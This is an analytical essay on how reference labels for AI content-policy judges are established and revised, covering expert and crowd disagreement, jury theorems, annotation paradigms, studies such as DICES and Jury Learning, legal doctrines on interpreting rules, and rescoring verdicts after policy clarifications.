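| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The technical report does not identify the people whose reading the golden labels record. In the launch post, OpenAI says it trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that preceded gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for "mirroring correct judgments from human experts", but different experts may have labelled the test. OpenAI has also released teen safety policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard and credits outside organisations, including Common Sense Media, with input, but that input does not establish who labelled the internal golden set.

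If the same policy experts supplied both the training rewards and the golden labels, Safety Reasoner's nine-point lead over gpt-5-thinking could come partly from having learned those experts' habits. OpenAI's other tests weakly support this suspicion. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model also beat gpt-5-thinking on a moderation dataset that OpenAI itself released in 2022, with an F1 of 82.9 per cent against 79.8, but trailed it by 79.3 to 81.0 on ToxicChat, a public benchmark of queries to an open-source chatbot. However, Safety Reasoner scored 81.3 on ToxicChat, slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking, and the tests differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

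Under the strict scoring rule, disputes among experts also accumulate across policies. If experts dispute 5 per cent of the labels under each of five policies, and the disputes are independent, the share of items with no disputed label is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption. The share would be 95 per cent if the same items were disputed under all five policies, and 75 per cent if every dispute fell on a different item.

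A judge can score above 77 per cent by matching the golden set's labels on some disputed items. If it matched every undisputed label and half of the disputed ones, it would be right on 97.5 per cent of items under any one policy, and on 0.975⁵, or about 88 per cent, under all five. To do better, it would have to predict which side the labellers take, which it can't learn from the policy text.

OpenAI does not report how many policies it used or how often its labellers disagreed. If there were five policies and the model's mismatches were independent, a score of 46.3 per cent would correspond to about 86 per cent accuracy under each policy. Disputes at the 5 per cent rate would lower an otherwise faultless judge's score to 46 per cent only if OpenAI had tested it on about thirty policies at once. So either the models made many errors of their own or the labels were much more open to dispute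 than in this example, and the published score doesn't show which.

### What experts see before they decide

People also find it difficult to apply several policies at once. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark of 2,000 cases built from 265 images. Each case combines an image with seven policies, and nearly every image breaks the rules in some cases and passes in others. The labels come from fixed rules instead of an expert panel. Three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon, and the majority answer is used. A rule for each policy then turns these facts into a verdict, so the authority is whoever wrote the rule.

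In an internal review, Song and colleagues ran two checks with human annotators. In the first, annotators saw the image and the policies but not the benchmark's label. Their answers matched the label on 88 per cent of cases in one half of the benchmark and 90 per cent in the other. In the second, annotators also saw the label and judged whether it was reasonable. They approved 95 per cent of the labels in each half. If the two checks covered comparable cases, then in at least 5 to 7 per cent of cases annotators approved the label when shown it but did not reach it independently.

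Song and colleagues conclude that a case can have a good label and still be easy to misjudge, because a small clause changes the answer. This is plausible. For example, one of their privacy policies blocks every image that does *not* contain an identity document or bank card. An annotator used to ordinary moderation could easily let a harmless landscape through. After seeing the answer, they would reread the rule and accept the label.

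The way the question was asked could also explain the gap. People who are shown an answer tend to look for reasons to support it, and "reasonable" is a weaker standard than "correct". If a clause has two defensible readings, an annotator might approve either label. The instructions told annotators to reject cases too ambiguous for a reliable benchmark, but someone who has just seen a sensible answer may not notice the ambiguity.

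When an expert panel settles a disagreement, a member who hears a senior colleague's verdict before giving her own is in much the same position as the annotators who saw the answer. Her agreement is weak evidence that the clause supports that verdict. The panel should collect independent verdicts before the discussion and keep them afterward.

For example, ten experts might split six to four on the leaflet reply and then settle on "no violation". The company may want its judge to follow that decision. But if the judge returns "violation", its verdict matches the initial votes of four experts, and an evaluator who has kept those votes can count it separately from a verdict in which the judge overlooked the leaflet. If all ten had independently returned "no violation" from the clause alone, the judge's verdict would be much harder to defend.

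## What does a majority of crowd workers show about a clause?

Most people who read a published policy have had no training in it. An evaluator can find out how these readers understand a clause by showing it to untrained raters, usually people who do small paid tasks online, and counting their verdicts. The crowd majority is the verdict most of the raters give.

One argument for using the majority vote as the reference label is that ordinary readers' interpretations are good evidence of ordinary meaning. A policy expert who has argued about leaflets for a year may no longer notice how a patient would read "dosage advice". The other argument is that a majority vote can filter out individual mistakes. A tired rater may overlook the leaflet, but most of a large group probably won't if they work separately.

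The two arguments rest on different assumptions. If the ordinary meaning of a clause is whatever most readers take it to mean, a vote among all of them would be right by definition. The evaluator then only has to check that the sample is large enough and resembles the policy's readers. The ten workers who split seven to three over the dosage reply were a very small sample. If readers in general were evenly divided, a random sample of ten would still split seven to three or more unevenly about 34 per cent of the time.

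The statistical argument assumes that a correct label exists independently of what the raters say. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind mathematical results about majorities. An evaluator who uses the argument therefore needs another authority, such as the clause's author, to define what makes a label correct.

### Condorcet's condition

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote cancels individual mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his result applies to a choice between two options, where each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If each rater is right 70 per cent of the time,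 a majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78 per cent, and a majority of eleven is right 92 per cent of the time.

When each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. This can happen on part of a golden set even if the raters do well overall. Suppose 80 per cent of the items are clear, and each rater gets them right nine times in ten. The other 20 per cent depend on a term the policy defines unusually, as Facebook did when it left autism out of its definition of a protected characteristic. Raters who haven't seen the definition get these items right only four times in ten.

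| Number of raters | Majority right on plain items | Majority right on misleading items | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 25% | 85% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 80% |

A majority vote of eleven raters is more accurate than a single rater, but a majority of 101 is less accurate than a majority of eleven because it gets almost every misleading item wrong. If the same raters had been right 80 per cent of the time on every item, independently of one another, a majority of 101 would almost never have been wrong. The raters' average accuracy is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which case applies to the golden set.

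The obvious remedy is to brief the raters on the definition, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in a 2016 working paper that voters' competence and their independence are in tension. For example, a briefing on the dosage clause may correct a misunderstanding that many raters would have had, but it also passes on any mistake it contains to all of them, as the experts' shared training does.

### Applying a rule and giving an opinion

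The meaning of a vote also depends on what the raters were asked. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply a belief stated in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own beliefs, as in an opinion survey.

Only prescriptive labels are direct evidence about a clause. If seven out of ten people say they dislike chatbots that quote doses, the company may decide it wants a stricter rule, but it has learned nothing about what its current rule covers. Many datasets don't make clear whether workers were asked to apply a rule or give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting labels neither capture the range of opinions properly nor reflect one rule applied consistently.

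They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second group but with only a short definition. The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

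| Question and guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own feeling, no guidelines | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had a rule to apply, yet its members agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little guidance tend to apply their own views. An evaluator who shows crowd workers the ten-word dosage clause and asks whether a reply breaks it may therefore collect their opinions about chatbots and medicine.

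Detailed guidelines would probably raise agreement among raters, but they also weaken the argument from ordinary meaning. Raters who have studied several pages about leaflets, translations and tablet strengths are no longer ordinary readers of the clause. Their majority shows how people understand the guidelines, which is useful mainly if the AI judge receives the same guidelines.

Disagreement also means something different in the two tasks. When raters are applying a rule, Röttger and colleagues, much like the Pinterest team, blame a split on misapplied or inadequate guidelines. A split among raters giving opinions may be what the survey was meant to find, or it may come from carelessness, and it is hard to tell which without a correct label to compare with.

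### Finding the facts and finding a violation

A developer might try to keep opinions out of the labels by asking raters only for facts, such as whether a reply states a number of tablets, without mentioning the rule. A computer would then apply the policy to their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same labels as asking people directly if an item breaks the rule.

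They invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features. A school meal, for example, broke the policy if it was high in sugar, had a significant amount of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each code they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled every item under each condition. They recruited 3,373 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

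Participants in the factual condition did not see the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of them. In the other condition, participants read the code, said whether the item violated it and then marked the features that justified their answer. In principle, both methods should produce the same share of violations.

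People judging the rule found fewer violations than people judging the features under all four codes. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. With 20 raters, a gap of 15 to 20 points is three or four votes, so a meal that 12 people would count as a violation from its features might get only eight or nine votes from people judging the rule, which would reverse the majority. The two conditions gave significantly different results on 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals, rising to 63 per cent among meals whose features people found hard to agree on.

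Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Participants judging the rule might have known more about the situation, so a third group reported the features after hearing what their answers would help decide, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. Their labels still differed from those of people judging the rule. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

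The researchers suggest that participants gave people the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly describing a skirt as short is only a mistake about a skirt, but wrongly finding a violation may harm the person wearing it. This fits with participants who judged the rule being less willing to report 11 of the 12 features at all. They seem to have wanted clearer evidence before calling a skirt "short".

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had judged whether items broke the rule. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data.

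These models count as too severe only if the people who judged the rule were right. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that they were, because such a system is meant to reproduce human judgements about violations. A literal reader could reply that the policy bans meals with a high sugar content, so a rater who thinks a meal is high in sugar should say so even if the cook would be upset. On this view, the factual labels follow the clause more closely, and the lenient raters have added an unwritten exception for close calls. The experiment can't settle this, but it shows that a crowd may give two different majorities for one clause, depending on how the evaluator words the question.

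It also matters for AI judges that work through a checklist of facts, as PolicyShiftBench does to produce its labels. If the reference labels come from people who judged the rule directly, a checklist judge could look too strict without having misread anything. Balagopalan and colleagues studied people and older classifiers, though, so a developer would have to test whether a language model's answers shift the same way.

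### Experts and the crowd on the same conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) allows a direct comparison between experts and an unusually large crowd. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each of 123 raters in the United States, recruited to balance age and ethnicity, rated all 350. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, with one expert proposing a label and a pool of five verifying it.

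The expert label and the crowd majority differed on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in only 4 per cent was it the reverse. An AI judge that always matched the experts would therefore score 66 per cent against the crowd, and about nine in ten of its "errors" would be false alarms.

These results don't show that the crowd misread a policy on a third of the items. Aroyo and colleagues wanted to capture different perceptions of safety, so many of the questions asked raters for their own judgement, and the answers are more like opinions than applications of a clause. Provocative conversations are also likely to divide people more often than ordinary ones. The experts write the guidelines for safety raters and may have applied standards that the crowd didn't know about.

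The crowd's leniency is still surprising given how the ratings were combined. Each rater answered 16 detailed safety questions about a conversation, and Aroyo and colleagues counted the rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes". This should produce more unsafe verdicts than requiring several "yes" answers would.

The order in which an evaluator combines raters' answers can determine the label. Suppose a medicine policy bans three things, and three raters assess one reply.

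| | States a dose | Suggests changing treatment | Discourages seeing a doctor | Breaks the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rater B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rater C | No | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

Two out of three raters say the reply breaks the policy, but no single clause has a majority behind it. The reply passes if the company takes a vote on each clause, but fails if the company first works out each rater's overall verdict, as Aroyo and colleagues and Balagopalan and colleagues both did. An AI judge that must name the clause it relies on could therefore agree with most raters that the reply breaks the policy, but cite a clause that most of them don't think it breaks.

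### Inferring the rule behind each vote

A vote doesn't show whether the rater misunderstood the task, read an unclear policy in her own way or held different values. Oesterling and colleagues looked for all three in the DICES ratings by inferring each rater's rule from her labels, and they call the inferred rules annotator policy models.

An inferred rule treats every text as safe unless it contains a concept, or a combination of concepts, that the rater tends to label unsafe. For example, when Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o's labels on texts about drugs and weapons, the inferred rule flagged any text that mentioned either weaponry or both substances and methods of taking drugs.

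To check that the method finds real differences, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The rule inferred from the first set of labels relied on drugs and not on weapons, and the second relied on weapons and not on drugs. Accuracy varied more than the paper's headline figure of over 80 per cent suggests. On the drugs and weapons texts, the inferred rules predicted 71 to 83 per cent of the verdicts of five AI raters, and about 90 per cent of the dataset's own labels. On a second dataset, the range for the AI raters was 74 to 80 per cent.

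For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues added concepts that describe what the user and the chatbot each do, such as asking a follow-up question. They fitted one rule to each person's ratings and another to the expert labels, then looked for conditions that appeared only in the person's rule.

Some raters marked safe responses as unsafe because of what the user said, so those votes don't show where the line for responses should be. If three of the seven workers who marked the dosage reply as a violation had been labelling the patient's question, the evidence about the clause would be four votes for a violation and three against. An evaluator shouldn't count the three mislabelled votes as "no violation", because those workers might still object to the reply. The evaluator should correct the instructions and ask them again.

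Other differences came from gaps in the policy. When a user said something objectionable and the chatbot changed the subject, the experts called the response safe, but some raters wanted an explicit refusal or correction. Some also objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, since this could encourage the user to continue. Oesterling and colleagues think the raters have a point about changing the subject, because the policy doesn't make clear whether that is an adequate response. A majority vote would label one such conversation, but the policy would still be unclear for the next one.

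They also fitted rules to the majority verdicts of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this reply unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, perhaps because they took it for medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Most groups had a rule of their own that flagged some conversations the overall majority had passed.

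These findings are best treated as leads to investigate. Oesterling and colleagues report accuracy for AI raters and for the labels that came with the datasets, but not for individual people in DICES, and 350 verdicts per person are not many for inferring a rule. Their count of 43,050 ratings also includes the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had set aside, and a rule inferred from someone who just clicked through the task wouldn't reflect any interpretation. They acknowledge that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why, so a company would still have to ask the college-educated raters whether they were worried about the tea.

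### Keeping the split or choosing the jury

An evaluator could keep all the votes instead of reducing them to one label. The dosage reply would go into the golden set as "70 per cent violation", so a later reader could see how divided the raters were. Keeping the votes would also make a judge's score easier to interpret. Suppose raters split 95 to 5 on 70 items out of 100 and 60 to 40 on the other 30. A judge that always returns the majority verdict scores 100 per cent against the majority, but agrees with a randomly chosen rater only 84.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6).

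A platform has to either remove a post or keep it, however, so somebody has to turn a 70/30 split into a decision. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that the numbers alone are a poor basis for that decision, because a designer usually needs to know who disagrees and why. In their system, the designer chooses whose votes count by specifying a jury of twelve with characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system then draws suitable people from those who labelled the training data, predicts how each would rate a new comment and combines the predictions into one outcome. It repeats the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on one set of jurors.

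On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. A version given only the groups a person belonged to was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This is a reason not to treat any juror as a spokesperson for a group.

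Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original labellers, and the juries changed the outcome for 14 per cent of comments. A developer who accepts whichever raters take the job is also choosing whose judgments count, even without thinking about who the raters are.

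The rule for combining votes also matters. In Gordon and colleagues' mathematical version, a jury finds a comment toxic if its average rating is above 1. If four jurors rate a comment 4 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is 1.33, so the comment counts as toxic. Under majority rule it would not, because two thirds of the jury saw nothing wrong with it. Counting it as toxic may be right if the four are the people it attacks, but that is a judgement about whose harm should count.

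Oesterling and colleagues propose a stricter standard that adds the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the rule inferred from the majority. The added rules can only create more violations, so the combined standard would flag everything the majority's rule flags and more. A platform may have good reasons to want this, but it would be adopting a broader policy and should say so in the policy text before scoring a judge against it.

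Choosing jurors helps establish what a clause means when some people know the relevant usage better than others. Members of a group targeted by a coded insult may recognise it when most raters don't, and on Condorcet's reasoning their votes deserve more weight because they are more likely to be right. The case for choosing jurors is weaker when everybody understands the item but they disagree about what the rule should forbid. A jury of seven pharmacists and five patients might reject the leaflet reply, while a jury of five pharmacists and seven patients might allow it. The company would get a single verdict either way, but whoever decided how many pharmacists to seat would have determined it.

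## Can the developer settle the meaning later?

When a developer's experts or crowd workers disagree about a clause, the developer can announce which reading it wants. The developer in the dosage example did this after six months, when it ruled that the assistant may repeat a printed leaflet. Such a ruling plainly applies to the verdicts a judge returns after receiving it. Its effect on the verdicts and labels from the first six months is harder to decide.

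### Clarifying a clause and amending it

A clarification states what a clause meant all along, while an amendment gives it a new meaning. Developers have a reason to call every announcement a clarification, because otherwise they would have to admit that the old text didn't do what they wanted. A better test is whether a careful reader who had seen only the old text could have reached the new answer.

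| Announcement about the dosage clause | Could a careful reader have reached it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a dose for a particular patient is advice | Yes, and hardly any other answer | States what the clause already meant |
| Repeating the printed leaflet is not advice | Yes, but also the opposite answer | Settles an open point |
| The clause also covers vitamins sold without a prescription | No | Amends the clause |

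The leaflet ruling passes the test, but that doesn't show the clause had always allowed leaflets, because a ruling that banned them would have passed too. The clause's author wanted every dose to come from a doctor or pharmacist, so the company has chosen the reading she would have rejected. It may be entitled to make that decision, but it isn't reporting what she meant.

The test is easy to apply badly, because a verdict often looks obvious once somebody has announced it. The annotators who checked PolicyShiftBench approved more labels when they could see them than they had reached on their own. A company should therefore give the old policy to readers who haven't heard about the ruling and ask them to list every verdict they could defend. If none of ten readers lists the new verdict, the company has probably amended the clause.

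The readers also need the policy as the company first published it. Suppose the developer rules that repeating a leaflet isn't advice, then that summarising one isn't, and then that multiplying the leaflet's dose per kilogram by the weight of the user's child isn't advice either. Each ruling differs only slightly from the one before. But the last allows the assistant to work out a dose for a particular patient, which the original clause clearly banned.

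### Revising the policy against a golden set

In the method OpenAI described in August 2023, policy experts and GPT-4 separately label the same small set of examples. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy's definitions and clarify the text. GPT-4 then relabels the examples under the revised policy, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI said this could cut the time it takes to change a policy from months to hours.

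A discrepancy between GPT-4's verdict and the experts' label can come from a model error, a labeling error, or a gap in the policy. Suppose the experts label the leaflet reply "no violation" and GPT-4 returns "violation". If GPT-4's stated reason is that the assistant chose the dose itself, that is a misreading of the reply, and the experts should leave the clause unchanged. If the reason is that the assistant told the patient to take an extra tablet, and the experts missed that sentence, they should correct their label. If the reason is that telling patients how many tablets to take is advice, the policy has a gap. The stated reason may not be the real cause of the verdict, so the experts also need to reread the item.

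The only remedy OpenAI names is a clearer policy. Experts who follow the steps without checking their own labels could rewrite a sound clause to match a labeling mistake. They could also miss gaps in the policy, because the method directs their attention to disagreements with GPT-4. If the experts and GPT-4 both allow translated leaflets, nobody will notice that the clause doesn't settle whether they are allowed, and the next judge may read it as prohibiting them.

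The loop is a sensible way to improve a draft before deployment. But the final score on the same examples no longer tests the judge independently, because the experts used those examples to revise the policy. At the extreme, they could copy each disputed example and its verdict into the policy, and the judge would only need to recognise the example.

A company can measure the difference by setting some replies aside. Suppose it has 200 labelled replies, uses 100 to revise the policy and hides the other 100 from everyone editing it. Under the original text, the judge agrees with the labels on 80 replies in each set. After several rounds of revision, it agrees on 96 of the revision set and 86 of the hidden set. The clearer policy has improved the judge's performance on new replies by about six points, and most of the other ten points in the revision set come from fitting the text to the replies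 the experts were looking at. Once the experts study the judge's errors on the hidden replies and revise the policy again, they need a new hidden set for the next test.

### A 2022 test set under later policies

Policies also change after a test set is labelled and before it is reused. When OpenAI tested models on its 2022 moderation dataset in 2025, it gave them its internal safety policies, one of which it had adapted "to account for subsequent changes". OpenAI does not explain which policy it adapted or how. It most likely did this to make the policy match the old labels again, since a judge is unlikely to reproduce labels made under a rule it hasn't seen.

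| Model | F1 on the 2022 set |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% |

If every model received the same policies, the results show which models came closest to the 2022 labels when working from that text. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 2.5 points higher than the general model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI notes that the difference between gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner is not statistically significant.

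The results don't show how often any of the models misread a policy. The shortfall of about 17 points from a perfect score could include misreadings, mistakes in the 2022 labels and policy changes that the adaptation did not undo. Even modest policy changes can lower the score of a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items have the old label "violation", and the current policy allows 30 of those and bans 20 others. A judge that applied the current policy without error would flag 290 items, 270 of which would match the old labels. Its precision would be 93 per cent, its recall 90 per cent and its F1 about 92 per cent.

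The ranking could also be slightly unfair. A model that had learned OpenAI's current rules during training might still apply them and lose points on the items where the rules had changed. If OpenAI adapted the policy after seeing the models' mismatches, the comparison would have the same weakness as a score from the revision loop, though nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that it did.

### Agencies that interpret their own rules

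US government agencies have long written regulations and later announced what they mean, often in the middle of a dispute. Under Auer deference, a doctrine named after a 1997 case, courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation even if the judges would have preferred another. The US Supreme Court set out the arguments for and against this practice at length in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

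James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first claim in 1982. A regulation allowed this if the Department of Veterans Affairs had not considered "relevant" service records. The department counted a record as relevant only if it bore on the reason for refusing the claim. Kisor argued that it could bear on any condition for receiving benefits. An appeals court found both readings reasonable and deferred to the department. The Supreme Court kept this doctrine of deference but sent the case back, because the appeals court had been too quick to call the regulation ambiguous and to assume that it should defer.

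Justice Elena Kagan defended deference partly by appealing to the author's intent: "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author." She conceded that this works less well if the drafters never considered the problem or if a long time has passed. She relied more on the argument that resolving a real ambiguity usually requires a policy choice, which an agency is better placed to make than a court. She added that one official answer spares the public a series of conflicting court rulings. Only three other justices joined this part of her opinion, but a majority of five agreed on the limits of deference, which translate fairly well to a content policy.

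| Condition for deference | What it would mean for the dosage clause |
|---|---|
| The rule remains ambiguous after careful interpretation | The developer may settle whether leaflets count, but may not add vitamins |
| The agency's reading is reasonable | It may not rule that telling a patient to double her tablets is acceptable |
| The reading is the agency's official position | A published policy note counts, but a trainer's remark in a chat doesn't |
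| The question calls for the agency's expertise | The policy team can weigh the risk of a misquoted dose, but has no special insight into the word "tablet" |
| The reading reflects fair and considered judgement | The developer may not adopt it merely to defend a verdict that a newspaper has attacked |
| The reading does not unfairly surprise people | It may not penalise users for relying on an earlier ruling |

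The requirement of considered judgement is especially useful for AI judges, because the same company may sell the judge, write the policy and supply the reference labels. It could then raise the judge's score by "clarifying" each clause the judge did badly on. The Supreme Court tells courts not to defer to a reading that is only a "convenient litigating position", and an outside evaluator could reasonably refuse to defer to a clarification that follows a poor test result.

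Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted to abandon the doctrine. An agency's staff and priorities change, he argued, so asking it about an old regulation is like asking a computer's latest user about an e-mail somebody else sent from it years ago. If the best reading isn't what the agency wanted, the agency can rewrite the regulation, but it must first publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. He objected that deference lets it get the same result without doing either.

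According to *Stare Decisis and Administrability* (Hammond and Walker, 2025), the justices split 5–4 on whether to overrule Auer and wrote four competing opinions. Lower courts have since struggled to apply the doctrine consistently, which suggests that companies might also find a list of conditions like this one hard to apply. The doctrine's future is also uncertain. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a related practice of deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. Squitieri's *Auer after Loper Bright* sets out two interpretations of that decision, one under which Auer is no longer good law and a more technical alternative. In its amicus brief in *Beaird v. United States*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the Court to overrule both Auer and Kisor.

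### Legislators who explain their laws later

Courts give legislators much less room to settle a statute's meaning later. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about a statute on vaccine injuries, the dissent relied partly on a later Congress's committee report about what the statute meant. The majority replied that such material, which lawyers call post-enactment legislative history, was "a contradiction in terms" and not a legitimate tool of interpretation. The people who wrote the report had not necessarily voted for the statute. Even if they had, they might have changed their minds, and nobody voting on the statute could have considered a report that didn't yet exist.

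The same reasons apply when a company offers a clarification as *evidence* of what an old clause meant. If the dosage clause's author has left, her successor's memory of what "we" intended is weak evidence. A note the author wrote when drafting the clause is much better evidence, because it predates the dispute over the leaflet reply.

A company can also claim the *power* to settle the meaning. In this respect it is more like an agency than a legislature, because it applies the policy every day and can appoint somebody to give official answers. This power gives it good grounds to decide what the clause means from now on, but much weaker grounds to change what the clause required last January.

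Gorsuch suggests that the rule-maker should rewrite the rule, which is also easier for a developer than for an agency. A developer can change the text without retraining the judge, and no rulemaking law requires it to publish a proposal first. It therefore loses little if its clarifications of points the policy left open apply only to later verdicts.

An exception is a clarification that states the only answer the old text allowed. A judge that let the assistant work out a patient's dose was wrong even before the developer clarified the policy. But the evaluator can show that error from the original clause alone.

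### Guidance that users could not see

A user may first hear of a clarification when the company defends its decision to remove a post, as happened in the Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021), case 2020-005-FB-UA. The Board reviews Facebook's moderation decisions and can reverse them. In October 2020, a user posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. It claimed that arguments should appeal to emotion and that truth doesn't matter. The user wanted to compare the sentiment with Donald Trump's presidency but added no comment. Facebook's "memory" feature had suggested resharing the post, which was two years old.

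Facebook's public rules banned praise or support for dangerous individuals and organisations. The company removed the post and later explained to the Board how it had applied the ban. It had designated Goebbels a dangerous individual, though it published no list of such people. It treated any quotation attributed to one of them as support unless the user made another purpose explicit. Its moderators also had to judge the post without reading the comments, in which the user's friends appeared to understand the comparison.

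A careful reader of the public rules would probably not have worked this out. The rules included an instruction to explain any post of a designated organisation's *symbols*, but no such instruction for quotations. A reader could fairly conclude that quotations needed no explanation, even though someone might take a bare quotation as a sign of approval. Facebook's moderators already had this guidance, but the user got it only after the removal, as would happen with a later clarification.

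The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. It found that the removal broke Facebook's public standard and fell outside the spirit of the policy. It also recommended that Facebook tell users which rule they had broken, publish a list or at least examples of dangerous individuals, and explain terms such as "praise" and "support" in line with its internal guidance. According to Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*, the company complied with the decision immediately.

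An AI judge that received only the public rules could have returned "no violation". That answer would have matched the Board's decision but been scored as wrong against labels from Facebook's moderators. A judge that also received the internal guidance should have returned "violation", because the user had given no explanation. The Board's decision shows that the company had given its moderators a rule it should have published or dropped, not that the second judge misread anything.

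The case tests more than interpretation, though. The Board also applied international standards on freedom of expression, and it considered the comments, the user's location and the election campaign. It accepted that moderators working at scale may sometimes need to remove posts about dangerous organisations when they have too little context. A company that used the Board's verdict as a reference label would therefore be scoring its judge on information and principles the judge never received.

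### Rescoring old verdicts

After clarifying a clause, a developer should still evaluate the judge's earlier verdicts against the text the judge received at the time, but use the clarified meaning to correct its records. If the judge blocked the leaflet reply in January and the developer allowed leaflets in July, the developer can release the reply and change its label without concluding that the judge misread the clause.

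Mixing the two can make a company choose the wrong judge. Suppose two judges each review 1,000 replies, 100 of which repeat a leaflet. Both judges match 850 of the other 900 labels. Before the clarification, leaflets count as violations in the golden set. Judge A flags all 100 and Judge B flags none. When the company reruns both judges with the clarified policy, Judge A allows 98 of the leaflets and Judge B allows all of them.

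| Verdicts scored | Labels used | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old text | Old | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| From the old text | New | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| From the new text | New | 94.8% | 95.0% |

Each judge appears ten points better than the other in one of the first two rows, although neither judge's verdicts changed. Each followed a defensible reading of the old clause, so neither gap is good evidence of how well they read. The last row shows that they are almost equally accurate once the policy settles the point. A company that updates its labels should therefore rerun its judges under the new text before comparing them.

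Developers should be more cautious with amendments. If the developer extends the clause to vitamins in July, a reply about vitamins from January still did not break the policy in force at the time. The developer may want to give that reply a new label to keep it out of future training data. But it should not count the reply in January's violation rate, or penalise a user for a post made before the new rule covered it. In a similar situation, the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's new reading that would have made people liable for longstanding conduct the agency had never addressed.

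To keep these uses apart, the company has to save the old labels when it adds new ones. An entry for the leaflet reply might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Version 3, with the full text, definitions and examples |
| Original label | Violation, 12 January, from the clause's author |
| Clarification | Repeating printed instructions is not advice, 14 July |
| Who clarified | Head of medical policy, in a published note |
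| Effect on the old text | Settled an open point |
| Current label | No violation, 15 July, under version 4 |

The date alone may not identify the policy. In their guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI and ROOST suggest that policy teams test alternative definitions side by side in live use, so two judges could receive different versions of the dosage clause on the same afternoon. The name of the person who clarified the clause is also useful, because if the head of medical policy manages the team that built the judge, an evaluator should check whether she issued her note before or after seeing the judge's score.

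## How far does a judge's accuracy move when the authority changes?

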